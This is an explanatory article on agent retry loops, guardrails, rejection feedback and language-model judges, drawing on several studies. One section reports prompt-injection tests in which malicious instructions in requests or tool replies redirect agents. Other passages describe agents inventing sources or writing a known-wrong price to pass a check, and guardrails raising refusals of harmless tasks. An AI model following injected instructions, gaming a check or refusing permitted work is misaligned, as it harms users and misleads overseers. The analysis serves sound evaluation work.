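If running the agent costs almost nothing, another attempt is worthwhile when *a_k*/*b_k*, the number of correct outputs the attempt adds for each wrong one, exceeds *L*/*V*, the harm of a wrong report divided by the benefit of a correct one. With equally difficult tasks, *a_k*/*b_k* is 4.75 on every attempt. The loop should therefore continue until an output passes if *L*/*V* is below 4.75, but if it is higher, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average. Because *a_k*/*b_k* stays the same, risk alone doesn't justify stopping after three or five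 attempts.

This changes when tasks are unequal. In the mixed case, *a_k*/*b_k* is 4.75 on the first attempt, 1.65 on the second, 1.15 on the third and 1.07 on the fourth. If a wrong report does as much harm as a correct one does good, retrying is still worthwhile. If it does one and a half times as much, the loop should stop after two attempts, and if it does twice as much, after one. At five times as much, the manager is better off without the agent. This might well be her situation, since a false report could lead her company to pay for a senseless pilot project, while a good one may save her a few days of reading.

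*V* and *L* depend on what happens when the manager gets nothing. If she would write the report herself, exhausting the retries does little harm. If she would miss a board meeting, getting nothing is already harmful, so a correct report is more valuable and a poor one less harmful by comparison. With the same guardrail, the right number of attempts can therefore be one at one company and four at another.

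### Measurements on programming tasks

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined whether a cheap model could match an expensive one by generating programs until one passed its tests. It used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, whose extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. A program that passed the original tests counted as correct only if it also passed the extended ones.

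Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem, without feedback from earlier attempts. Stroebl and colleagues left out problems where a program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. This made *t*, the probability that a correct program is accepted, effectively 1, so the experiment covers only false accepts.

The false accepts described in the paper are mostly ordinary programming errors. For example, a model called CodeGen-6B had to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list, but its function also rounded every number down to a whole number. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. In another problem, Code Llama 7B's program for sorting a list of number words lost any word that appeared twice. Other programs were correct but too slow for large inputs. The false accepts also followed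 instructions about naming, line length and comments less often than the correct programs did, which neither set of tests examined.

A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. For several of these models, even unlimited attempts would have produced a smaller share of correct results than GPT-4o achieved with one attempt and no check. Similarly, the formulas show that the agent in the invented case can be right at most 83 percent of the time, however often it retries, so an agent that is right 85 percent of the time without a guardrail does better.

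Stroebl and colleagues then scored the results with a penalty for false accepts. A correct program earned 1 point, a false accept lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and ending with no program scored zero. Extra attempts carried no penalty. They shuffled the 200 programs for each HumanEval problem 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every attempt cap up to 200. With a 4-point penalty, the best cap was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

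A simple model in the same paper explains the low numbers. It divides the problems into easy and hard, as in the mixed case above, with values based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. Easy problems make up 58 percent of the total. The language model succeeds on 87 percent of attempts at easy problems and 13 percent at hard ones, and the tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. With these values, the rule for another attempt gives about 5.1 correct programs for each wrong one among those that pass on the first attempt, 1.4 on the second and 0.7 on the third. From the third attempt on, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right, so a retry does more harm than good even if accepting a wrong program is only as harmful as accepting a correct one is beneficial.

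The pattern's strength varied by model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command families, it rose much more gradually, and the best cap on attempts was much higher when false accepts did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this difference. Most of the problems may be hard for a weak model, so that removing the few easy ones doesn't change the remaining mixture much, but this is a guess.

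All of these models and benchmarks are now old, so the particular caps are unsuitable for current systems. The method of finding a cap still applies, but it needs a set of outputs that someone has checked more thoroughly than the guardrail does.

### Stronger models and the same tests

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* finds that better models tend to have a higher *f* as well as a higher *p*. It reanalyses the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released and measures the share of each model's wrong programs that passed the original HumanEval tests. The share was 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, one of the weakest models, and 31 percent for GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by this share, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 for ten models on MBPP+, and the two rankings also matched for three models on CodeContests, a set of programming competition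 problems.

This is compatible with the finding that weaker models have more false accepts, because the two papers divide by different totals. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* divides the false accepts by all of a model's wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues divide them by all the programs that passed. Suppose two models write 1,000 programs each, and the tests accept every correct one. The weak model gets 100 right. Of its 900 wrong programs, 1.5 percent pass, which is about 14, and they make up 12 percent of everything that passed. The strong model gets 900 right. Of its 100 wrong programs, 31 percent pass, which is 31, but they make up only 3 percent of everything that passed because 900 correct programs passed too.

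The likely explanation is that a weak model's wrong programs often don't work at all, whereas a strong model's wrong programs fail only in some case that the tests leave out. The rate *f* therefore depends on both the agent and the guardrail, and a developer has to measure it again after changing the model. In the first invented case, a new model that was right 80 percent of the time would raise the ceiling from 83 to 93 percent if *f* stayed at 0.3. If *f* rose to 0.4, the ceiling would be about 90 percent, and a developer who kept using the old value would underestimate the share of accepted reports that are wrong by about a quarter.

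Some checks give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer sets the threshold for passing. For these, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* traces the effect to the threshold. It compares two versions of Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems, using 19 reward models (models trained to score answers). When both versions had the same threshold, the larger one's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. When each version had its own threshold, set so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce. The larger version's answers had scored higher whether right or wrong. A word count or a unit test can't be adjusted this way, so the only remedy is a better test.

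### False rejects and perfect checks

False rejects do less damage in a retry loop than false accepts. A false accept ends the loop with a wrong output, but after a false reject the agent can produce another correct one. In the invented case with equal tasks, the guardrail rejects 30 correct reports on the first attempt. With three attempts left, about 24 of those tasks end with a different correct report, five with a false accept and one with no accepted report.

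*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* makes the stronger claim that in a loop that regenerates until something passes, rejected correct answers "cost throughput, not precision". This is exactly true only if the guardrail never accepts a wrong output. Otherwise, each false reject gives the agent another chance to produce a wrong output that passes. The five tasks above ended badly for this reason. The effect is small when false rejects are rare. But if the guardrail accepted only half of the correct reports and still accepted 30 percent of the wrong ones, four attempts would give 63 percent correct deliveries and 25 percent wrong ones, compared with 82 and 17 percent before.

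Without retries, a false reject discards a correct output. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports an example from SWE-bench Verified, where a language model judged an agent's repairs. With one attempt per fault and no check, the agent repaired 32.5 percent of the faults. When the judge had to approve each repair, the figure fell to 25.1 percent because the judge rejected correct repairs.

Retries also can't help if the guardrail rejects every correct output, as the 1,000-word minimum does when every good report is shorter. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether checks ever reject all correct solutions to a task in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) shows that they do, at least when language models write the checks. Depending on which model wrote the checks, between 87.9 and 96.0 percent of false rejects came from checks that rejected every output they were given. Roughly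 a third of the checks in one batch of 222 rejected everything. A loop with such a check always uses up its attempts, so raising the cap only adds failed attempts and their cost.

The other extreme is a check that never accepts a wrong output. A proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof written in a formal language only if every step follows, comes close. If *f* is zero, *b* is too, so *a* equals *s* and the ceiling is 100 percent. False rejects, including correct proofs that the program can't finish checking in time, then only add attempts, provided that some correct proofs get through. The user still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses what she wanted to prove.

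In the invented case where all tasks are equally hard, a perfect check would raise correct deliveries after four attempts from 82 to 97 percent, and the other 3 percent of tasks would produce no output. With tasks of mixed difficulty, correct deliveries would reach 83 percent, and the other 17 percent would run out of attempts. A perfect check replaces every wrong delivery with either a correct one or no output, but it doesn't make hard tasks easier.

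No such check exists for the manager's report, but a loop with a low cap doesn't need one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that an imperfect check lowers the rate of correct deliveries by at most *N* × *f* × (1 − *p*), compared with an otherwise identical check that never accepts a wrong output. If the guardrail accepted 1 percent of wrong reports instead of 30, a loop with four attempts would lose at most 1.6 percentage points. This limit grows with the cap, so the same check may not be good enough for a loop with four hundred attempts.

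## What the rejection message does to the next attempt

In a blind loop, the agent has the same chance of success on every attempt at a given task. With a rejection message, that chance can rise or fall from one attempt to the next, because the agent also works from its earlier output and the reason that output was rejected.

Suppose the manager's agent has written a 1,080-word report with four approved sources. The loop can rerun the original task, return the draft with a note that it failed, or return the draft with a note that it failed because it needs a fifth source.

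If the loop only repeats the task, the agent starts over. The new report may have five sources but only 900 words, because the agent has no record that its first draft was long enough. If the agent gets the draft and a bare "rejected", the message doesn't identify the problem, so the agent might rewrite a part that was fine. If it also gets the reason, it can leave the text alone and look for one more source.

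Specific reasons should help most when a task has many requirements. If an agent meets each of five requirements 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a fresh attempt meets all five only 33 percent of the time. An agent that has already met four and retries only the fifth succeeds 80 percent of the time, assuming the fix doesn't break the other four. But revising a draft leaves its other errors in place. If the agent misunderstood the manager's question, adding a source won't correct that, whereas a fresh attempt might.

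### How much information a message carries

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) measures the information in a rejection message in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a program has one fault, and only one of 1,000 equally likely edits would repair it. Identifying the right edit takes about 10 bits. An agent that tries one edit and learns only that it failed gains about 0.0014 bits, because it has ruled out just one of the 1,000 edits.

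A message can include more than the verdict. Let *L* be the location of the fault, *b* the verdict, *y* the result the program returned, and *τ* the trace, a record of the program's values at each step. If *I* is the information that each of these gives about *L*, then

```
I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)
```

The trace determines the result, and the result determines the verdict. Each step can lose information but can't add any, and a bare verdict carries at most one bit.

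These are upper limits, and a model may not be able to use everything in a long message. Longer messages also don't reliably contain more useful information. "Four approved sources, five required" almost completely identifies the fault in the manager's report, while a paragraph from a model judge about the report's lack of depth may give the agent little information beyond the fact that it failed.

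### When the message leaves out the real fault

A message can also be accurate but omit the fault that matters, as happened in the 3,997 attempts that Amit Verma analyzed. Nine model configurations answered questions in three steps: identifying the people or things in the question, gathering facts, and writing the answer. At each step, the model had to return JSON that followed rules on details such as the length of text fields. If the output failed validation, the loop returned it with the errors, and the model could retry up to three times.

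Although 28.2 percent of all attempts failed, 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the failure rate would have been 9.3 percent.

All 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed validation because the model wrapped its JSON in a code fence (markers that make text display as code), which the instructions forbade. The parser couldn't read past the opening marker, so the error message reported only invalid JSON. On the second attempt, 240 outputs validated and 165 still had the fence. No output had a fence from the third attempt on, and 451 of the 475 cases eventually produced a valid output.

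The other 24 used up all their retries, and in each one the final attempt still had a text field that was too long. The same field had been too long in the first attempt, inside the fence. In 23 of the 24, the second attempt had a fence too, so the model received the length error only once, just before its last attempt. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether Haiku can shorten a text when told to.

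Across all the models, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages listed only a parse error, although the output also broke another rule. Haiku received 350 of them. Amit Verma proposes removing the fence before validation, so that the message lists the rule the model still has to meet, but did not test this. Removing the fence would also have prevented many retries. By the study's counts, 261 of Haiku's 475 first attempts were valid apart from the fence, more than the 240 that passed on the second attempt.

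The same problem can arise when a loop has several checks and stops at the first one that fails. If the manager's report is too short, has too few sources and contains a dead link, the agent may learn of these faults one at a time. With a cap of four attempts, it would then have the full list only for its last attempt. Running all the checks before composing the message avoids this.

The study's high completion rate is limited evidence for retrying. Every retry included an error message, so the results don't show how many outputs would have passed on a retry without one. The checks also tested only form. A model that shortens a field to fit the limit may cut the fact the answer depends on, and the run would still count as complete.

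### Feedback compared with a fresh attempt

A retry loop nearly always beats a single attempt, with or without feedback. To find out what the rejection message contributes, an experiment has to compare retries that include it with fresh attempts that use about the same amount of compute.

As Amit Verma notes, Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models didn't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without an outside signal. In the same year, Olausson and colleagues found that repairing code was often no better than generating independent samples. Both studies used models that are now old. According to surveys cited in *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), unclear experimental protocols can also exaggerate the benefit of self-correction.

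*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Yuvraj Verma, 2026) uses placebo-style controls to separate the effects of the parts of a rejection message. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small programming models, wrote solutions to 378 short Python problems. When a program failed, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. It received the original task again, the failed program with a notice that it was incorrect, the failed program with the test results, or the failed program and test results with an instruction to diagnose the fault before rewriting. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

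| Model size (parameters) | Original task only | Failed program and bare notice | Failed program and test results | Test results and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, retries with test results solved 12 percentage points more problems than a single attempt, but fresh attempts added 18 points and cost less, so the gain is not evidence that feedback helps. Compared with the bare notice, test results made no significant difference at any model size, even though they quoted inputs from the same tests that decided whether the program passed.

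The likely cause is anchoring, meaning that a model shown its failed program tends to stay close to it. When the prompt included the failed program, between 33 and 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with between 2 and 14 percent of fresh attempts. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the harm, because adding two solved examples from other tasks had no significant effect.

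Across six configurations, including two models from another family, anchoring on the failed program did the most harm to the models that solved the fewest problems on their first attempt. At 7 billion parameters, no condition was significantly better or worse than fresh attempts. The result therefore applies mainly to small models and is weaker evidence about the much larger ones that run most agents today.

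Other evidence suggests larger models make better use of feedback. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five repair attempts with five independent samples on HumanEval. Stronger models gained more from the error messages, while weaker ones gained more from the variety of independent samples. However, only the repair attempts ran with randomness set to zero, so feedback alone may not explain the difference.

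Adnan and Kuhn tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger than those Yuvraj Verma tested, and chose only tasks on which feedback had already failed. The four Qwen2.5 models first had five chances to repair each program using ordinary error messages. For each task that still ended in a wrong result, the models then got six more calls, either as six fresh attempts or as a new repair loop. In the new loop, the message included the failed program with the values of its variables written next to each line.

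On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, fresh attempts solved 227 of the 1,014 remaining tasks and the loop with traces solved 299. (The paper's abstract gives 26.7 percent for the traces, but the counts for the four models add up to 299, or 29.5 percent.) The advantage of the traces grew with model size. Fresh attempts solved 26 percent of the remaining tasks for the smallest model and 16 percent for the largest, while the loop with traces solved about 30 percent for every model. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again unless the prompt contains something new.

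On BigCodeBench, 28 percent of the repair attempts that used ordinary error messages returned exactly the same program as before. With traces, this fell to 8 percent. More information wasn't always better, though. When the message traced every failing test instead of only the first, the number of repaired tasks fell from 299 to 261.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, fresh attempts solved 29 of the 449 remaining tasks and attempts with traces solved 22, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the tests were hidden, and when one of those failed, the model learned only that it had failed. But traces didn't help with the visible tests either. This may be because the hard part was choosing the right algorithm, and a trace of the wrong algorithm shows only that it is running as written.

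The 227 successes on BigCodeBench show that a repair loop that has failed five times can still succeed by starting over. The experiment included only tasks on which the repair loop had failed, so it can't show that an ordinary repair loop is worse than fresh attempts. Some of those failures were bad luck, and any second try would have solved a few. Adnan and Kuhn took the six fresh attempts from the Debugging Decay Index, a method for studying how repair weakens over successive attempts. In Yuvraj Verma's tests, about half of all the improvement came in the first two retries, and by the seventh there was almost none, with or without feedback.

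Feedback has worked better when the check is reliable and shows where the fault is. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had language models write rules for controlling systems, including a robot on a grid. The program PRISM then calculated the lowest probability of success that the rules allowed. If that was too low, the feedback listed the situations in which the robot was most likely to fail, the rule that applied in each, and the risk of each possible move.

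In one case, the robot had to avoid a moving obstacle with a probability of at least 70 percent, but its rules achieved only 19 percent. The rejection message showed that one rule allowed only a move down, during which the robot could slip sideways into the obstacle. In its next answer, the model changed that rule to exclude risky moves. The messages never gave the best move, because the model might have memorized it for one map instead of writing a rule that works on others.

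PRISM could verify the rules in a larger share of cases with this feedback than with independent restarts. Arya and colleagues still ran several separate repair loops and chose from all their results, because a single loop could stall on a poor first answer. Developers can do the same on a smaller scale by letting the agent repair a draft once or twice, then having it start again without that draft.

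There is less evidence outside programming. In *From Outcomes to Components* (2026), three models proposed repairs for four cases of faulty traffic demand. When told only whether traffic loss had gone down, the models kept exactly the same repair targets in all 12 revisions. When told where errors remained, they kept the same targets in seven of ten revisions. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the pattern that a score alone does little to make a model try something else.

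### Safety guardrails that return feedback

Two 2026 studies apply the same idea to safety. Their guardrails block an unsafe output or action and also return an explanation of the problem, so that the agent can still finish the legitimate part of the task.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a system that inspects each step an agent plans before the agent carries it out. The guardrail can let the step proceed, make the agent refuse the task, or return an explanation and prompt the agent for a new plan, up to three times per step. Because the loop runs on individual steps, it can prevent an unsafe action that a check at the end of the task would only detect afterward.

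The main test combined 51 ordinary tasks with 40 malicious instructions to make 2,040 cases. The malicious instruction appeared either in the user's request or in a tool's reply. Sun and colleagues compared an agent without a guardrail, TRIAD with an ordinary language model as the guardrail, and TRIAD with the same model after training on examples of explanations. The table gives averages for four agents, which ran on Qwen3-32B, Kimi 2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

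| Percentage of cases | No guardrail | Untrained guardrail | Trained guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the request: attack succeeded | 79.9 | 5.6 | 13.0 |
| Instruction in the request: user's task completed | 15.4 | 26.3 | 64.5 |
| Instruction in a tool reply: attack succeeded | 69.0 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Instruction in a tool reply: user's task completed | 41.5 | 26.5 | 72.7 |

The untrained guardrail stopped slightly more attacks than the trained one, but mostly by making the agent refuse the whole task. With the trained guardrail, the agent completed far more tasks. It also seldom needed many retries, since the next plan resolved 93 percent of the requests for a new one.

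ToolSafe, an earlier system in the comparison, gives the agent a general hint to try safer tools. When the malicious instruction was in a tool reply, Qwen3-32B as the agent completed 16 percent of the users' tasks with ToolSafe and 62 percent with TRIAD and its trained guardrail. The difference can't be attributed entirely to TRIAD's clearer messages, because the two systems also use different guardrail models that reject different plans.

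The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.1, which was already fairly resistant. When the instruction was in a tool reply, the agent completed 70 percent of tasks without a guardrail and 73 percent with TRIAD, although successful attacks fell from 27 to 11 percent.

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested messages about finished outputs. Its guardrail scores a text from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. Of 4,276 outputs from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 426 scored below 7. Each went through three procedures with up to three attempts: a retry without feedback, a repair by the same model with feedback, and a rewrite by a separate safety model with feedback.

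Retrying without feedback brought 49.1 percent of the outputs up to the threshold, compared with 60.3 percent for repair by the original model and 96.9 percent for repair by the safety model. However, the safety model's rewrites averaged 3.65 on a five-point scale of usefulness, down from 4.70 for the outputs before any repair. The original model's repairs averaged 4.78 and the retries without feedback 4.74, which is not a significant difference.

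The paper's main result, 96.9 against 49.1 percent, comes from a comparison that changes the model as well as the message. The fairer test of feedback has the original model write both versions, and it showed a gain of 11 percentage points. When Verma and colleagues left out the three qualities on which nearly all outputs failed, the gain was 7 points (86.6 against 79.8 percent). They also developed the guardrail that decides what counts as a success, so other researchers should repeat the test with an independent measure of harm.

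In a second experiment, the same four models worked through 400 scenarios with tools. Without a guardrail, 10.6 percent of runs included an unsafe action. Checking actions in advance reduced this to 7.7 percent, and returning feedback so that the agent could change its plan reduced it to 7.1 percent. The difference between 7.7 and 7.1 percent could easily be due to chance. The paper reports stable task completion across all conditions, but the level is uncertain because the text gives 70 to 71 percent and a chart caption gives 34 to 38 percent.

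### How a false reject becomes harmful

In a blind loop, a false reject only costs an attempt. With a message, it also tells the agent that something correct is wrong.

Suppose the manager's report correctly states that a pilot project would cost $40,000 a year. A model judge relying on an outdated page that gives $25,000 rejects the report for stating a false price. In a blind loop, the agent would probably find the right price again, and the judge would keep rejecting it until the attempts ran out, leaving the manager with no report. If the message tells the agent that the price should be $25,000, the agent can pass by changing it. The manager would then get a report with a false price that the judge has checked and approved.

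In the case with 1,000 equally difficult tasks, the guardrail rejects 310 first attempts, of which 30 are correct. With three blind retries, those 30 tasks end in about 24 correct reports and five wrong ones. If the agent instead follows the message in 20 of them and passes with a report that is now wrong, the 30 tasks would end in only about eight correct reports and 22 wrong ones. To make up for the 16 lost correct reports, the messages would have to raise the success rate on the other 280 rejected tasks from 80 to about 86 percent.

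This may be a good trade, since only about one message in ten is false. But that proportion rises as the agent improves. If the agent is right 95 percent of the time and the guardrail stays the same, the guardrail rejects about 48 correct reports and 35 wrong ones. More than half of the messages would then prompt the agent to change a correct report. A team that upgrades its agent but keeps its old guardrail may therefore turn useful feedback into harmful feedback.

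The wording of a message can make this worse. TRIAD's template includes an instruction for the agent to treat the guardrail's feedback as authoritative. On harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, the four agents refused 0 to 4 percent without a guardrail and 12.5 to 19 percent with TRIAD. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the drop in scores on these tasks to refusals. The user can see a refusal, but a changed price looks like any other number in the report.

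Revisions can also make an output worse when the rejection message is correct. In Verma and colleagues' tests, the same model's repairs left 169 outputs below the threshold, and 21 of those were worse than before.

The message can avoid some of this harm by giving the evidence for the rejection instead of only ordering a correction. For example, "The judge's source, dated 2024, gives $25,000" would let the agent compare the two prices and find out which is current. This helps only if the agent can also report that the guardrail is mistaken. If passing the guardrail is the only way to finish, an agent that knows the right price still has a reason to write the wrong one.

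### What a message can and cannot repair

Format errors are the easiest to repair, because the message can name the rule and the agent needs no new knowledge to follow it. Haiku's code fences were gone by the third attempt. But in Amit Verma's study, one run of GPT-4o-mini used up its retries without matching a required identifier pattern, even though each error message named it. The original instructions hadn't mentioned the pattern.

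A retry can also fix an omission if the missing material exists and the agent can find it. When the rejection message identifies a missing section on costs, for example, the agent can look for that material next. When the message identifies a specific violation, such as a dead link or a quotation that doesn't match its source, the agent can replace that item. In these cases the agent should keep the rest of the draft, and the loop should run every check again in case the repair broke something else.

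A rejection message can't supply knowledge that neither the agent nor its tools can reach. If the only reliable figures on a quantum computer are in a confidential contract, telling the agent that its estimate is unsupported won't give it a better one. The agent could remove the estimate or say that it is uncertain, but only if the guardrail accepts a report without a figure. A message also can't make up for a lack of ability. On the competition problems, a more detailed account of what the program did was no substitute for knowing which algorithm to use.

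Sometimes the requirement is too strict. In Amit Verma's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 18 times because its texts were slightly over the length limits, for example 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma checked the same outputs against higher limits, all 18 passed. If the lower limits served no purpose, raising them would have been better than sending the model any message.

Finally, a requirement may be impossible to meet honestly. If only three credible sources on the manager's subject exist, the agent can't find the required five by searching more. Each rejection message about the two missing sources makes the agent more likely to add irrelevant ones or invent them, and a guardrail that only counts links will accept either.

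## Language models as the check

Some requirements have no mechanical test, such as whether the sources in the manager's report are relevant to her question, so developers use a model to judge them. *GPBam* (2026), a set of German public law exam cases, uses model judges for the same reason. Two sound legal essays may share little wording, so similarity to a reference solution is a poor measure of quality, and marking by lawyers is expensive.

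However, judges make mistakes, and many of their mistakes are systematic. A second call would often correct a random mistake, but when the mistake is systematic, the judge tends to accept the same wrong report every time, as well as other reports with the same kind of mistake.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge generates its verdict like any other text, and what it can check depends on what its prompt contains besides the criteria and the agent's output. Suppose the manager's report says a pilot costs $25,000 a year but cites a page that lists the cost as $40,000. The judge can compare the two figures if the page is in its prompt. Otherwise, it can rely only on how the sentence reads and what the model retained from training, which may predate the price.

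*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how often a language model accepts wrong answers when it judges them without access to the solutions. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, answered 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, which held its accuracy to about 21 percent. The same model then judged those answers and accepted 65 percent of the wrong ones, although it solved 93 percent of the problems when it worked through them itself. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, the effect that also keeps small models close to their own failed programs. When the judge sees a finished answer, it assesses whether the answer looks plausible instead of working out whether it is right.

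### Polished work and strict judges

Judge models tend to give high ratings when they have no reference answer. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated single responses to 5,000 prompts. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, probably because most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

Wahi found cases where a judge gave high scores to well-styled code with serious faults. In one, the code of a backend service never released the memory it reserved, so the service would crash under sustained load. On a five-point scale, the judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional names, while a human expert gave it 1. Another piece of code contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge scored it 4 and described the error handling as defensive. The judge had found the relevant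 lines but misjudged them, so an instruction to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

Judges can also be too strict, or strict about the wrong thing. One of Wahi's agents correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term in a contract, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. It accepted only about 3 percent of the answers that human raters considered wrong, but rejected 15 percent of those they considered correct, often because they weren't specific enough.

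A strict judge suits a retry loop better than a lenient one, because false rejects do less damage there than false accepts. In the invented case with 1,000 equally difficult reports, a judge with these error rates would raise the accuracy ceiling from 83 to about 98 percent. But the error rates come from a judge that had an official answer to compare with, and there is none for the manager's report.

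### Mistakes the judge shares with the agent

When the agent and the judge run on the same model, as they do with CrewAI's plain-language guardrails, the judge may favor the agent's writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which judges recognized and preferred text from their own model. Later work linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge as well as to the model family, so changing providers may not remove it.

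More seriously, both models can misunderstand the task in the same way. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write short Python programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them, using the documented settings of DeepEval, an evaluation library. Each run had 12 rounds of eight programs, and the best two from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from tests and half from the judge. Gozel also ran hidden tests that did not count toward the score.

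One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. The ranges 1 to 2 and 3 to 4 don't touch, but most of the programs merged them. In the two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs failed the hidden tests despite scoring at least 0.8 out of 1 from the judge. For one of them, the judge cited the faulty line as its reason for a perfect score. The mismatch between scores and test results was present from the first round, which points to a shared misunderstanding more than to gradual adaptation.

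When Gozel asked Opus 4.8 to solve the task itself, it succeeded in one of three tries. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three, and with Haiku as the judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. So developers can't assume that the most capable model available is the best judge for a given task. The study covered only four tasks, two of which showed no gap. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses evaluators.

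A judge from a different model family may not help either. Zhou gave Qwen's wrong answers to two other judges. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48 percent of them, fewer than Qwen itself did, but Gemma 3 12B accepted 76 percent.

### When more votes lower accuracy

Developers often call a judge several times, or call several judges, and follow the majority. This removes random errors, which make a judge's ratings of the same text vary from call to call. A wrong answer that most calls accept still passes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote would accept them too.

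The paper assigns each output its own probability that a single call accepts it. Majority voting pushes probabilities above one half toward certain acceptance and those below one half toward certain rejection. Let *t₁* and *f₁* be the shares of correct and wrong outputs that one call accepts, and *tₖ* and *fₖ* the shares that a majority of *k* calls accepts, where *k* is odd. As before, *p* is the probability that an output is correct. Then

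```
accuracy ceiling with k calls = p × tₖ / (p × tₖ + (1 − p) × fₖ)

k calls lower the ceiling if fₖ / f₁ > tₖ / t₁
```

In other words, voting lowers the ceiling if it multiplies false accepts by more than it multiplies true accepts.

Suppose again that 600 of the 1,000 first attempts produce correct reports and 400 produce wrong ones. The judge always accepts the same 570 correct reports and always rejects the other 30, so voting doesn't change those verdicts. A single call accepts 120 of the wrong reports on average, which can happen in different ways. In one case, half of the wrong reports contain a persuasive mistake, and each call accepts any of these with a probability of 60 percent and never accepts the rest. In the other case, each call accepts any wrong report with a probability of 30 percent, independently of the other calls.

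| Calls per report | Persuasive mistakes: wrong reports accepted | Persuasive mistakes: ceiling | Independent errors: wrong reports accepted | Independent errors: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 82.6% | 120 | 82.6% |
| 3 | 130 | 81.5% | 86 | 86.8% |
| 9 | 147 | 79.5% | 40 | 93.5% |

A developer who measured only the average false-accept rate would see 30 percent in both versions and couldn't tell whether eight more calls would help or do harm.

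Voting can help even when it increases false accepts. In an example from the paper, the agent is right 40 percent of the time and voting raises the false-accept rate from 47 to 60 percent. The judge is also unsure about the correct answers, and voting raises their acceptance rate from 60 to 100 percent, so the ceiling rises from 46 to 53 percent.

On MATH-500, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised false accepts by 5.2 percent and true accepts by 2.6 percent. By these pooled figures, voting should lower the ceiling, and it did so on 61 percent of the problems. But the average per-problem ceiling hardly moved, and the share of correct final answers changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut false accepts by 25 percent and raised true accepts by 7 percent. The share of correct final answers rose by 1.2 percentage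 points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

Even on GPQA, nine judge calls were too many when judge calls and new answers shared one budget. With each judge call counted the same as a new answer, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best allocation, and always using one scored 2.6 points below it. The answers in both tests came from Llama 3.1 70B, so the right number of calls for a current agent could be quite different.

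Errors are strongly correlated among current models too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, the three were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation *ρ* between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

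```
effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4
```

The figure measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how often the majority is right. On RewardBench, the majority was right 93 percent of the time, about one point more than the average judge. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the average judge.

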